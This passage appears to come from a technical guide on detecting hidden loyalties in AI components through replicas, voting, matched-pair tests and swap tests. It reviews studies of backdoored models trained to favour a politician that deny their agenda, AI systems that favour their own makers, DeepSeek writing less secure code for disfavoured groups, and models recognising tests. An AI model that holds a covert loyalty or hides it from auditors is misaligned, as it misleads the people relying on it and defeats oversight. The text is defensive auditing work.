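The operator should first rule out candidates that share an obvious source with the specialist. It can run the lineage tests on the specialist and each candidate, and ask each supplier who owns it, which models its product calls, and where the training data came from, including any text that other models wrote. A candidate trained on the specialist's rankings is the worst choice, since it may have learned any bias in them directly.

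The operator can then compare the remaining candidates' accuracy and shared mistakes on jobs with known answers. Family names alone may not show which candidates make similar mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared one judge from Google's Gemma family with two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and found that the larger Qwen judge's errors were more similar to the Gemma judge's than to the smaller Qwen judge's.

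A different kind of method, such as a physics-based calculation or a simple statistical model trained on the laboratory's own measurements, may be a better replica than another large model. It would probably disagree with the specialist more often, but it would be much less likely to share any hidden loyalty the specialist has.

No test can establish complete independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when failures are extremely rare. The same problem applies to loyalties that activate only under rare conditions. Two components may make few of the same mistakes on 200 jobs and still share a loyalty that depends on a project code absent from all 200.

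### Comparing open-ended outputs

Two components that return rankings agree if they choose the same top four. Two honest literature summaries will almost never use the same words, so the operator has to decide in advance what counts as a disagreement. The operator can reduce each summary to a list of the papers cited, the materials recommended and the reasons for rejecting others. If the literature service and its replica each return 30 materials and 20 appear on both lists, the overlap is 20 of 40 distinct materials, or 50%. The ten materials that only the replica found are possible omissions by the literature service.

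For code, it is better to compare what programs do than how they are written. Knight and Leveson checked 241 results from each run. They gave every student the same function for comparing decimal numbers because harmless rounding differences had looked like failures in an earlier experiment. An operator that compares numerical predictions should similarly set a tolerance before seeing the answers.

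If an AI model judges whether two texts agree, a person should check a sample of its decisions, including some in which it saw no difference. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they shared the mistake. Goel and colleagues also say that researchers still lack a good similarity measure for free text, partly because existing ones are sensitive to style.

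### Voting with two or three components

With a specialist and one replica, the operator can detect a disagreement but cannot settle it by vote. A second replica makes a majority possible. If each of the three components made the wrong choice between two options 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

Shared mistakes reduce this benefit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families and found that together they gave about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. Under a common formula, n equally correlated votes are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation. Nine judges worth 2.2 votes have a correlation of about 0.39, and three judges with that correlation would be worth about 1.7 votes. The estimate for three judges is only a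 rough guide, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cautions that such values may not carry over to other panels.

A vote among several models often fails to beat the best single model. In the Colombian law benchmark, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model alone on 90.5%, though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, a vote among the three most accurate models only matched the best one, at 90.0%.

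Voting did much better in the experiment with coding agents. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About two thirds of the groups never failed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that mixed committees of AI judges resist manipulated inputs better than single judges.

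If only one member has the loyalty, a vote should work better against it than these benchmarks suggest. The benchmarks show votes failing because many models make the same mistake, but two honest replicas have no reason to share the specialist's tilt, so the specialist can change the result only when the replicas disagree. If they split on 10% of two-option choices, the specialist has the deciding vote in about 5 of the 50 jobs that concern the principal, compared with the 20 it could tilt without a vote. Those five would be jobs where the options are nearly equal, which makes a tilt hardest to notice.

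Votes on the whole top four rarely produce a majority, because there are 4,845 ways to choose four candidates out of 20. The operator can instead let the components vote on whether each candidate belongs in the top four. The operator also needs a rule for ties. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) settled three-way splits by taking the alphabetically first option. That is harmless in a benchmark, but in a pipeline it would favour any supplier whose alloys' names come early in the alphabet. Running a calculation on the tied candidates is safer.

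The operator should record every vote, because the final result doesn't show how often the specialist was outvoted. If a specialist is outvoted 20 times a month on the same company's alloys, that pattern is useful evidence, even if none of those votes affected the research.

### Cost, and tasks without a replica

If a replica costs as much per job as the specialist, repeating all 1,000 jobs doubles the bill, and a second replica triples it. Repeating only the 50 jobs that involve one suspected principal adds 5%. The operator could also repeat 100 random jobs a month for another 10%, but collecting the 1,800 needed to detect the loyalty in the example would take a year and a half. Repeating random jobs therefore mainly helps to catch larger or more frequent tilts. Sending jobs to another supplier also reveals to that supplier which materials the laboratory is studying, and some contracts may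 forbid this.

*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that a vote among 12 models multiplied the cost without beating the best single model, and suggests consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain. This rule saves money when the aim is accuracy, but it is poor for detecting a hidden loyalty if the specialist reports its own uncertainty, because it may report high confidence in a biased ranking. The operator should choose which jobs to repeat and shouldn't tell the specialist which they are.

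Some specialists have no replica, often because only one supplier has the necessary data, but the operator may still find a weaker substitute. A general-purpose model or a small in-house model might disagree with the specialist on 30% of jobs for reasons unrelated to any loyalty, which makes random sampling impractical. But checking 20 principal-related jobs, with an alarm at ten disagreements, would still detect the loyalty in the example about 80% of the time. A human expert could also rank the candidates in 20 jobs, if the operator hides the suppliers' names and the specialist's answers.

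Repeating the work reveals little when a task has many acceptable answers, even if the second component is perfect. Two honest models asked to propose a research question will usually propose different ones, so a single disagreement is almost no evidence of a hidden loyalty. The operator can break such a task into parts that it can check, such as whether the component considered a given list of materials, and test those parts with jobs whose answers it already knows. It can also collect many proposals and count how often each company would benefit from them.

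## Measuring whether a component's differences favour one party

Any two components differ for reasons unrelated to loyalty, so the operator has to measure whether the differences favour one party. Counting how often each company benefits from a component's answers is a cruder, less useful form of this test.

### Two measures of divergence

Suppose we repeatedly ask the catalyst specialist and a reference to choose the best of three alloys, A, B and C. The table shows how often the reference and two possible versions of the specialist choose each alloy.

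| | A | B | C | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 30% | 20% | – | – |
| Specialist that leans towards A | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.10 | 0.021 |
| Specialist that leans away from A | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.10 | 0.021 |

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For the first specialist it is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2, or 0.10. Someone who sees a single choice, equally likely beforehand to have come from the reference or this specialist, can guess its source correctly at most 55% of the time.

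*Kullback-Leibler divergence* uses ratios of probabilities instead of differences:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

P(x) is the reference's probability of outcome x and Q(x) is the specialist's. For the first specialist, the sum is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.15), or about 0.021 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This is how much evidence one of the reference's choices gives, on average, about whether the reference or the specialist made it. The evidence adds up over independent choices, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 142 choices on average.

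The operator can calculate either measure directly if it has token probabilities from both components. If it has only the returned text, it has to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs, and chance inflates the result. Two samples of 100 choices from the same component would differ by about 0.08 in total variation on average, almost as much as the real difference in the table. The estimated Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if the reference's sample includes an alloy that the specialist's sample does not.

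A bigger problem is that neither measure shows the direction of a difference. The two specialists in the table lean in opposite directions but have the same scores. Tests that confirm which model is behind an API have the same limitation.

Averaging over many jobs can also hide a large tilt. Suppose the specialist matches the reference on 98% of jobs, but on the other 2% it raises A from 50% to 90% and shrinks B and C in proportion. The divergence on those jobs is 0.51 nats, but the average over all jobs is only 0.01. If the sample contains none of the affected jobs, the average is zero.

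### A loyalty that ordinary conversations did not reveal

Such an average can reveal little, as shown by the models that Lamerton and Roger trained to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician. They started from the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The loyalty activated when a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician. Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

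On 200 new conversations that met the activation condition, each model showed the loyal behaviour about 70% of the time. The rate was at most 2.5% in conversations that lacked the condition and at most 1% in conversations about a different politician.

On ordinary conversations, the models diverged from the originals by between 0.0019 and 0.0043 nats per token. These conversations did not meet the activation condition, so the divergence would have been just as low if the models had been loyal every time the condition was met. Someone installing a loyalty can also aim for low divergence, as these researchers did.

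A figure of 0.0043 is large enough to detect. At that rate, a checker who has the original model's token probabilities needs roughly 700 tokens to reach odds of 20 to 1 that a model is not the original. But the checker learns only that someone fine-tuned the model, which a supplier of a specialist model would have said anyway.

### Asking a model about its loyalties

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without looking inside them, using five methods with fixed prompts. In the first, they asked the model whom it served. In two others, they wrote the opening words of the model's answer or of its private notes, hoping it would complete a confession. In the other two, they prompted the model without the usual chat format or let it write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 replies per model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge.

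| Level | What the auditor knew | Highest verified detection rate in the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The activation condition, but not the principal | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the activation condition | 17% |
| 5 | Both | 33% |

The 17% is five of 30 replies, all to direct questions put to the 7-billion-parameter model, and the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 34%. The zero rates are more certain, because the five methods together gave 150 replies per model at each level. Knowing whom a model serves seems to matter more than knowing when it acts. An operator with no suspect will probably learn nothing from questioning a component.

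Questioning can also produce false confessions. The researchers used an AI judge to screen the replies and warned it that models under pressure often invent hidden loyalties to satisfy a leading question. Even so, when they read the 106 replies the judge flagged, they found that only 71 were genuine.

The researchers also used Petri, a program in which one AI model audits another through longer conversations. It could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals at the first four levels. At level 5, the researchers read the transcripts themselves and found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of the audits of the three loyal models. But they also found it in 70% of the audits of the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had not been trained to be loyal and apparently went along with extreme requests in general.

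Swapping the principal distinguishes between these two explanations. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. With the fixed prompts, the detection rate was 18% for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others. In the longer audits with Petri, the real principal also differed from the others on three of four scores.

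The samples were again small. The 18% is nine replies out of 50, compared with at most four out of 50 for any of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size in about 12% of comparisons. The swap also stopped working in Petri's audits at level 4, when the auditor did not know the activation condition. Testing every combination of 20 possible principals and ten possible conditions, with 20 audits of each, would take 4,000 audits.

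Reading the training data worked much better. The researchers mixed conversations that taught the loyalty with ordinary ones, then asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. When one conversation in eight taught the loyalty, seven received the worst rating, and five of those taught it. When one in 32 did, three received the worst rating, and one of those taught it. Finding even one such conversation would be enough to start an investigation.

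In their conference abstract, Lamerton and Roger conclude that black-box checks probably need to be combined with monitoring of the training data and inspection of the model's internals. The buyer of a hosted specialist can seldom do either. The training examples in this study were also easy to recognise because they encouraged political violence, whereas a list that ranks one company's alloy one place too high is hard to tell from an unbiased list.

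### Matched pairs

The swap can be turned into a measurement for a component that never confesses to anything. A *matched pair* consists of two jobs that are alike in everything except which party gains from the answer. The operator gives both jobs to the component and to a reference, and calculates

D = (component − reference on the job that benefits A) − (component − reference on its twin that benefits B)

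Suppose the catalyst specialist scores candidates from 0 to 10.

| | Specialist | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job that benefits A | 7.8 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| Twin that benefits B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 0.1 |

D is 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5 points in A's favour. Comparing only the specialist's two scores would have given 0.7, but the reference also scored A's alloy 0.2 points higher, so some of that gap probably comes from the alloys' chemistry. Comparing the specialist with the reference on A's job alone would have given 0.6, but the specialist seems to score everything slightly higher than the reference does.

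One pair proves little, because D varies from pair to pair for honest reasons. If its standard deviation is 1.5 and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting an average D of 0.5, the number of pairs is

n = [(1.96 + 0.842) × 1.5/0.5]²

or about 71. The constant 1.96 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% when the operator looks for a tilt in either direction. With 71 pairs, it would raise an alarm if the average D were above 0.35 or below −0.35. The negative side matters because a component can also serve its principal by marking down a rival.

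The operator therefore needs a pilot study, perhaps with 30 pairs, to estimate the standard deviation. If it is 3 instead of 1.5, the operator would need about 283 pairs instead of 71. The pairs also have to cover different jobs. Running one pair 71 times would show precisely how the specialist treats that pair, but an oddity of its alloy could explain the result.

An average D of 0.5 doesn't show whether the specialist favours A or disfavours B. The comparison should be repeated with several parties in place of B. If A comes out ahead of all of them, favouritism towards A is the more likely explanation.

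The average also doesn't show how often the loyalty acts. In the running example, the specialist tilts 40% of the jobs in which the principal has a stake, so an average of 0.5 would mean a tilt of 1.25 points in the tilted jobs and none in the rest. If the loyalty needed a project code that appeared in only one pair out of 50, the same tilt would give an average of 0.025, and the operator would need about 28,000 pairs to detect it. The test therefore works best for broad activation conditions. The operator should copy details such as project codes, customer names and dates from real jobs into the pairs, in case the condition includes one of them.

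Many components don't return scores. If the specialist returns only a ranking, the operator can use the candidate's position or record whether the candidate reached the top four. For a literature summary, the operator can count the papers that support each party's material. The same formula applies in each case, though the standard deviation will differ.

If the reference shares the tilt, the subtraction removes that tilt from D, so the operator should choose the reference as carefully as any other replica. The operator needs a reference when the twin jobs involve different materials, but not when they differ only in a company name that has no bearing on the answer.

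### Testing many possible principals

If the operator tests 20 possible principals at a false-alarm rate of 5% each, an honest specialist has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so the rate for each test is 0.25%. The constant 1.96 then becomes 3.02, and the operator needs about 134 pairs for each principal. With only 71 pairs, the operator's chance of detecting the tilt would fall from 80% to about 42%.

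Twenty times 134 is 2,680 pairs, or 5,360 jobs for the specialist and the same number for the reference. At 1,000 jobs a month, the specialist's jobs alone equal more than five months of the pipeline's normal work.

Testing in two rounds takes fewer pairs. In the first round, the operator runs 36 pairs for each of the 20 parties and keeps those with an average D above 0.25. The real principal has an 84% chance of being kept, and about three of the other 19 parties will be kept by chance. In the second round, the operator runs 134 new pairs for each of the four remaining parties and corrects for four tests instead of 20. This takes 1,256 pairs in total and detects the tilt about 77% of the time.

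The second round has to use new pairs, because chance results from the first would otherwise count twice. The operator should also write down the list of parties, the pairs and the thresholds before seeing any results. Someone who looks through the answers and then tests the company that seems to do best has in effect tested every company.

A statistically clear tilt may not indicate loyalty, because AI models also treat organisations unevenly for other reasons. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that texts about certain companies, such as Cameroon Railways and Venezuela's state oil company, were repeatedly among those that models classified least accurately. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* therefore advises looking for unequal treatment that exceeds a model's normal variation between organisations.

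The operator can measure this variation with decoys, companies for which nobody would plausibly corrupt a catalyst model. Suppose it tests 20 decoys in the same way and their average D values have a standard deviation of 0.3. A suspect with an average of 0.5 is only 1.7 standard deviations from zero, and about one decoy in 20 would score at least that high. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the same suspect would stand out clearly. Testing more pairs can't settle this, because it makes the suspect's average more precise but doesn't change how unusual its treatment is.

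### Drawing up a list of principals

To build the list of parties, the operator can start from the decision the component influences. For each kind of answer the component gives, the operator asks who would gain money, reputation or access if that answer moved in a particular direction. The operator then uses the bill of materials and what the supplier has said about ownership and data sources to identify which of these parties could have influenced the component.

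Banerjee and Aarne compare possible attackers by motive, skill, resources and means of access. In their assessment, states have few budget constraints and can recruit insiders or compromise a supply chain. An insider already has access to the training data and infrastructure but is limited by their own expertise. Terrorist groups have less skill and money, and would most likely poison public datasets. For a catalyst specialist, an insider at the supplier with a financial stake in one of the materials seems a more plausible attacker than a terrorist group.

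A first list for the specialist in the running example might contain:

- the supplier and its two largest investors
- the developer of the base model and two data vendors
- six manufacturers of commercial catalysts
- five holders of patents on candidate materials
- two rival laboratories and one state-backed materials programme.

Some of these 20 parties may share an interest. If an investor gains only when the supplier sells more of its own alloy, the same pairs test both, and the operator can count the investor and supplier as one party. This shortens the list and makes the correction less severe. It also means that a positive result points to an interest that several parties may share.

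Parties with both a strong interest and a known route to the component should get the most pairs, and the others can share a smaller number. A principal missing from the list may still be detected if its materials happen to serve as twins for another principal's, since those pairs would then repeatedly give negative values of D.

### Building pairs when no names appear

Pairs of jobs are easy to make when the job names the interested party, because the operator can copy the job and change only the company name. A catalyst job usually contains only compositions and properties, so it has no company name to change, and the party's interest is in a material, a patent or a method.

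For a *material*, the operator looks for two candidates that are about equally good but benefit different parties. It might pair alloys that have nearly the same adsorption energy in the pipeline's quantum-mechanical calculations, contain similar elements and have been studied about equally often. It then adds each to the same set of 19 other candidates. The reference's scores correct for some of the remaining differences.

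A patent can supply more closely matched pairs. If it covers alloys with between 10% and 20% nickel, the holder would earn a licence fee on an alloy with 10.5% but not on one with 9.5%. The two should be chemically similar, unless the property changes sharply at 10%.

The operator also needs some distant twins, because twins that are too similar can fail to reveal a loyalty. One version of Lamerton and Roger's 7-billion-parameter model was trained to be less selective about whom it served. It showed the loyal behaviour in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, although the true number is probably about 13, given the judge's errors. These cases clustered on politicians who resembled the principal. The judge flagged nine of 17 conversations about one of them and none of 11 about another. A specialist that learned to favour one company's nickel alloys might likewise favour all nickel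 alloys, and pairs from either side of the patent's limit would then not reveal the preference.

For a *method*, such as a measurement technique that requires one company's instrument, the operator can swap its results with those of a rival technique. The company's technique then has the better data in one job and the worse data in its twin. An honest reviewer's preference should follow the data. If the component recommends the company's technique by a wide margin in the first job and hardly changes its recommendation in the second, the name of the technique is influencing it.

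The operator also has to randomise the order of the candidates, since some systems favour the top of a list. A chemist who doesn't know who benefits should read a sample of the pairs and say which candidate looks better. If the chemist keeps choosing A's candidates, the pairs are not evenly matched. The operator should mix the pairs with real jobs, like any other probes, and send the two halves of each pair at different times.

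### Comparisons of commercial models

Finke and Casper (2026) used much the same logic as D in *Corporate Loyalty*. They asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was. The analysis subtracted the general tendencies of each model, story, judge and prompt, and estimated how much more favourable a company's models were to that company than the rest of the data would predict. The researchers registered their hypotheses and method in advance.

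On a scale where 1 means a model favours its own company as much as possible, the result was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. All four were statistically significant after correction for seven tests. The results for Alibaba, Meta and Google were close to zero. Nobody would notice an effect of 0.036 in a single answer, so this is good evidence that the method can detect small biases.

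The measured tilt is not evidence of a hidden loyalty in the sense used here, because nobody knows whether it was deliberate. Finke and Casper give three possible explanations. A company might have deliberately trained its models to protect its reputation, or it might have done so by accident, for example by training them on documents written by its staff. The models might also have developed the tendency without any part of their training being aimed at it. The tilt could look the same in all three cases.

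At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least partial. This could be real progress, but newer models may be better at recognising tests. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models wrote that the user might be testing them, usually with invented documents. An operator can reduce the risk that a model recognises the test by building its pairs from real jobs.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) used matched prompts for tasks that are closer to research. In one, a user with an interesting job at one company had a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, cited a paper on making dull jobs more interesting in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also described the same paper as more favourable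 to changing jobs when the offer came from Anthropic.

A literature service with a hidden loyalty could do the same thing, and each answer would look reasonable on its own. Most models in this task mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of cases. Claude Fable 5 did so in more than half of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but mentioning a conflict of interest doesn't correct the list of papers. OpenAI's models showed no bias in this task, and Google's were slightly biased against Google.

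In another task, which resembles the work of an AI reviewer, Betley and colleagues gave two coding agents sets of four answers, all written by the same model but randomly labelled with the names of four different models. An unbiased agent would choose each name 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled OpenAI's GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on the proofs.

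Both agents became unbiased when the researchers told them to load only the questions and answers. A vaguer instruction to load whatever was appropriate for a fair assessment worked for Claude Code but not for Codex. An operator can also remove the names before the job reaches the reviewer, which protects against this kind of bias whatever its cause. The researchers caution that they developed most of the tasks on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

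There is much less evidence from models with implanted loyalties. At a hackathon in July 2026, one participant audited a 7-billion-parameter model that the organisers had trained to have a loyalty. The model denied any hidden agenda when asked. Given the same business and legal scenarios with only the company's name changed, it recommended strict scrutiny for the control company and made excuses for the company it was trained to favour. The result is consistent with the case for matched pairs, but it is weak evidence because testing one model known to be loyal can't show how often the method would wrongly flag a model with no hidden loyalty.

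### DeepSeek's code and political triggers

The best-known comparison of this kind, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), looked for harm to disfavoured groups. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks. It added phrases to the system prompt that were irrelevant to the task but said whom the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan. With 121 versions of the prompt and five runs of each task, each model received 30,250 requests. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so a filter in DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the results.

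When the prompt had no added phrase, 19% of the code had serious vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after writing a full plan in its reasoning.

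In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community and found severe flaws every time, including an administrator's page that anyone could open. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws.

The Tibet figure is less conclusive than it looks. It compares a prompt that mentions both an industrial control system and Tibet with a prompt that mentions neither. A better comparison would be with a prompt that mentions an industrial control system somewhere else. Each version of the prompt also produced only 250 answers. If the baseline comes from the same number of answers, chance would produce a gap of this size about 3% of the time, while a Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons would require that probability to be no more than 0.04%. The result for Tibet as a whole may well be stronger, because the word appears in several versions of the prompt.

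An AI judge decided which code was vulnerable and agreed with a human expert on 91% of 85 answers. That is accurate enough to find an eight-point gap, unless the judge itself reacts to the political words. Hiding the prompt from the judge would rule this out where the code doesn't repeat those words.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training for this purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things. The association could then have spread to unrelated tasks. If so, the insecure code would reflect ordinary bias rather than a hidden loyalty.

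The first results became public in September 2025. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, recorded nearly twice as many flaws in code for certain groups. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gave the same figure for code intended for the Islamic State and reported that DeepSeek had not officially responded at the time. The full report in November claimed a smaller increase of up to about 50%.

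*SecDrift* (2026) tested whether mentioning an industry changes the security of code from several models, including DeepSeek-R1. The overall change of 2.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, and the industries differed from one another by up to 4.0 points. Although the study did not repeat CrowdStrike's experiment, its results mean that some of CrowdStrike's eight-point gap could come from the industrial setting rather than the mention of Tibet.

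*SecDrift* also shows how refusals can distort a comparison. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate of vulnerable code, 1.8%, but it wrote code for only 43% of the prompts. If a model declines the difficult tasks, the code it writes will look safer. An operator that compares matched pairs should therefore count refusals and missing answers as results, because a specialist can disadvantage a rival's alloy by returning no score as well as by returning a low one.

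The topics that are politically sensitive in China are well known, which gave CrowdStrike's testers an advantage that most operators lack. For each job, the operator of a catalyst pipeline has to use patents, ownership records and sales to work out which of the 20 candidates somebody might pay to promote.

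## Investigating an alarm

A single alarm is weak evidence of a hidden loyalty, because loyal components are presumably rare. Suppose that 1% of components are loyal and that a test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 components, 10 are loyal and 990 are honest. On average, the test flags 8 of the loyal ones and 49.5 of the honest ones. The probability that a flagged component is loyal is therefore 8/(8 + 49.5), or about 14%.

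The operator then gives the flagged components a second, independent test with the same error rates. It flags 80% of the 8 loyal components, or 6.4, and 5% of the 49.5 honest ones, or about 2.5. The probability that a component flagged by both tests is loyal rises to 6.4/(6.4 + 2.5), or about 72%.

Nobody knows what share of components have hidden loyalties. If it were 0.1% instead of 1%, the probability of a hidden loyalty after the same two alarms would be only about 20%.

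### Why a second test needs new data

The probability rises to 72% only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. If the operator analyses the same jobs again with a different statistic, an honest component that looked biased because of an unlucky set of jobs will probably look biased again. Suppose the second analysis flags half of the honest components and nine tenths of the loyal components that the first one flagged. That leaves 7.2 loyal components and about 25 honest ones, so the probability that a component flagged twice is loyal is only about 23%.

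New jobs help less if the same unreliable judge scores them. When Lamerton and Roger compared their AI judge with human labels on 50 conversations, all five of the judge's errors were false alarms.

Even independent tests detect only that a component favours one party, which can have an innocent cause. Suppose 30 of the 990 honest components favour one party for innocent reasons, and the tests flag them at the same rate as components with hidden loyalties.

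| | Before testing | After one alarm | After two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal components | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Honest components with a real tilt | 30 | 24 | 19.2 |
| Honest components without a tilt | 960 | 48 | 2.4 |
| Probability of a real tilt | 4% | 40% | 91% |
| Probability of a loyalty | 1% | 10% | 23% |

More tests of the same kind would bring the probability of a real tilt close to 100%, but the probability of a loyalty would never exceed 25%. To learn more about whether there is a loyalty, the operator has to find out what causes the tilt.

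### The order of work

The operator should first save the inputs, outputs and version records of the affected jobs, including system prompts, settings and any retrieved text. It should do this before contacting the supplier, who can change a hosted model at any time.

A replay from saved records may not match the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved the state of a test environment for AI agents at 24 points and restored five copies of each, using a fixed script in place of an AI model. The copies always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run at 9 of the 24 points in one setting and at 20 in another. The snapshots had omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved and restored that position, every replay matched the original.

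An operator should compare its replays with the original run as well as with each other. Hosted models may never reproduce a run exactly, so the operator should measure how often they do.

The next step is to repeat the test on fresh matched pairs. If D, the measure of one-sidedness, falls to about zero, the first alarm was probably due to chance. But a model with a hidden loyalty doesn't always show it. Three models that Lamerton and Roger trained on diluted data showed the loyal behaviour in 55.5% to 64.5% of test conversations that met the activation condition. In 300 longer audits by an AI auditor, the behaviour appeared only three times.

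If the tilt persists, the operator can run a *component-swap test*, which repeats the saved jobs with one component replaced and the rest of the pipeline held fixed. Reading the records is a poor substitute, because the reader can only guess what would have happened with a different component. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites a benchmark on which the best method identified the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that scoring against a single official answer may be too harsh, because such failures often have several plausible causes.

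Shah's method can swap the model from a chosen step onward or replace the text that a tool returned. It can also redraw the same step from the same model as a control. Suppose the catalyst specialist reads retrieved text about each candidate, and company A's alloy reached the top four in 60% of 200 saved jobs. The reruns might look like this:

| What the operator changed | Jobs with A's alloy in the top four |
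|---|---|
| Nothing (same specialist, new run) | 59% |
| Specialist replaced by a replica | 44% |
| Retrieved text replaced by a clean copy | 58% |

Each figure can vary by chance by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction, so only swapping the specialist made a clear difference. If the operator wants to know how the tilt affected the final result, they have to continue the rerun through all the later steps.

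Swapping one component at a time can mislead if two act together. Suppose A's alloy wins unfairly only when the literature service omits a rival's best result and the specialist also adds a bonus. Replacing either component removes the whole effect, so each looks fully responsible. Shah uses Shapley values, which average a component's contribution over all combinations of the others. This method would assign each of these two components half the effect. Four external components have only 16 combinations, so the operator could run them all, but Shah validated the method only on small artificial examples with known answers.

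The specialist may not be the biased component. The same 15-point drop would occur if the replica marked A's alloy down, so the operator should swap the reference too. If D is 0.5 against two references from different suppliers, the specialist is the component that treats A differently. If D is 0.5 against the first reference and zero against the second, the first reference is. Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that cross-checks between companies work because a single principal is unlikely to have compromised all of them. That argument is weaker if the suppliers share training text.

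Finally, the operator should put other companies in A's place. If the specialist gives every large manufacturer the same advantage, the bias is real but isn't a loyalty to A.

### Other explanations for a tilt

Five other explanations can produce a tilt that survives these steps.

| Explanation | What the operator should find if it is correct |
|---|---|
| A's material really is better | Calculations and measurements support the specialist's scores over the reference's |
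| Bias from training data | The tilt extends to other well-studied materials, whoever owns them, and is weak for A's obscure ones |
| The supplier's policy | The documentation or system prompt contains a rule that would produce the tilt |
| A silent model change | The tilt begins on a particular date, when the answers to stored probes also change |
| Instructions injected into retrieved text | The tilt disappears with clean text, and other models may show it when they read the original text |

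The operator first checks whether the favored option is better on its merits, because a correct preference needs no further explanation. The operator also has to account for how often each company appears across all jobs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of successful attacks in a collection of agent tests arrived through replies from outside services, but 84.6% of the test tasks used that route. Similarly, if 85% of all jobs include A's alloys, finding them in 85% of suspicious jobs is little evidence of a hidden loyalty to A.

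Biased training data or a silent model change doesn't rule out a hidden loyalty. Someone may have biased the data on purpose, or the change may have replaced an honest model with one that has such a loyalty. Injected text may also be deliberate, but then the loyalty isn't in the component, and replacing the component wouldn't fix the problem.

A supplier's policy is easier to confirm if the supplier publishes the instructions it gives its model. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about Grok after xAI told it to assume that media viewpoints were biased. But an instruction may not reflect company policy. In a post that Willison quotes, xAI's Igor Babuschkin attributed another prompt change to an employee who had not asked anyone for confirmation.

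### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up the views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering controversial questions. In one answer about Israel and Palestine, 54 of 64 citations concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt. He asked which side of the conflict the model supported and demanded a one-word answer. The model searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the conflict and replied "Israel". AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behaviour with a question about colonising Mars.

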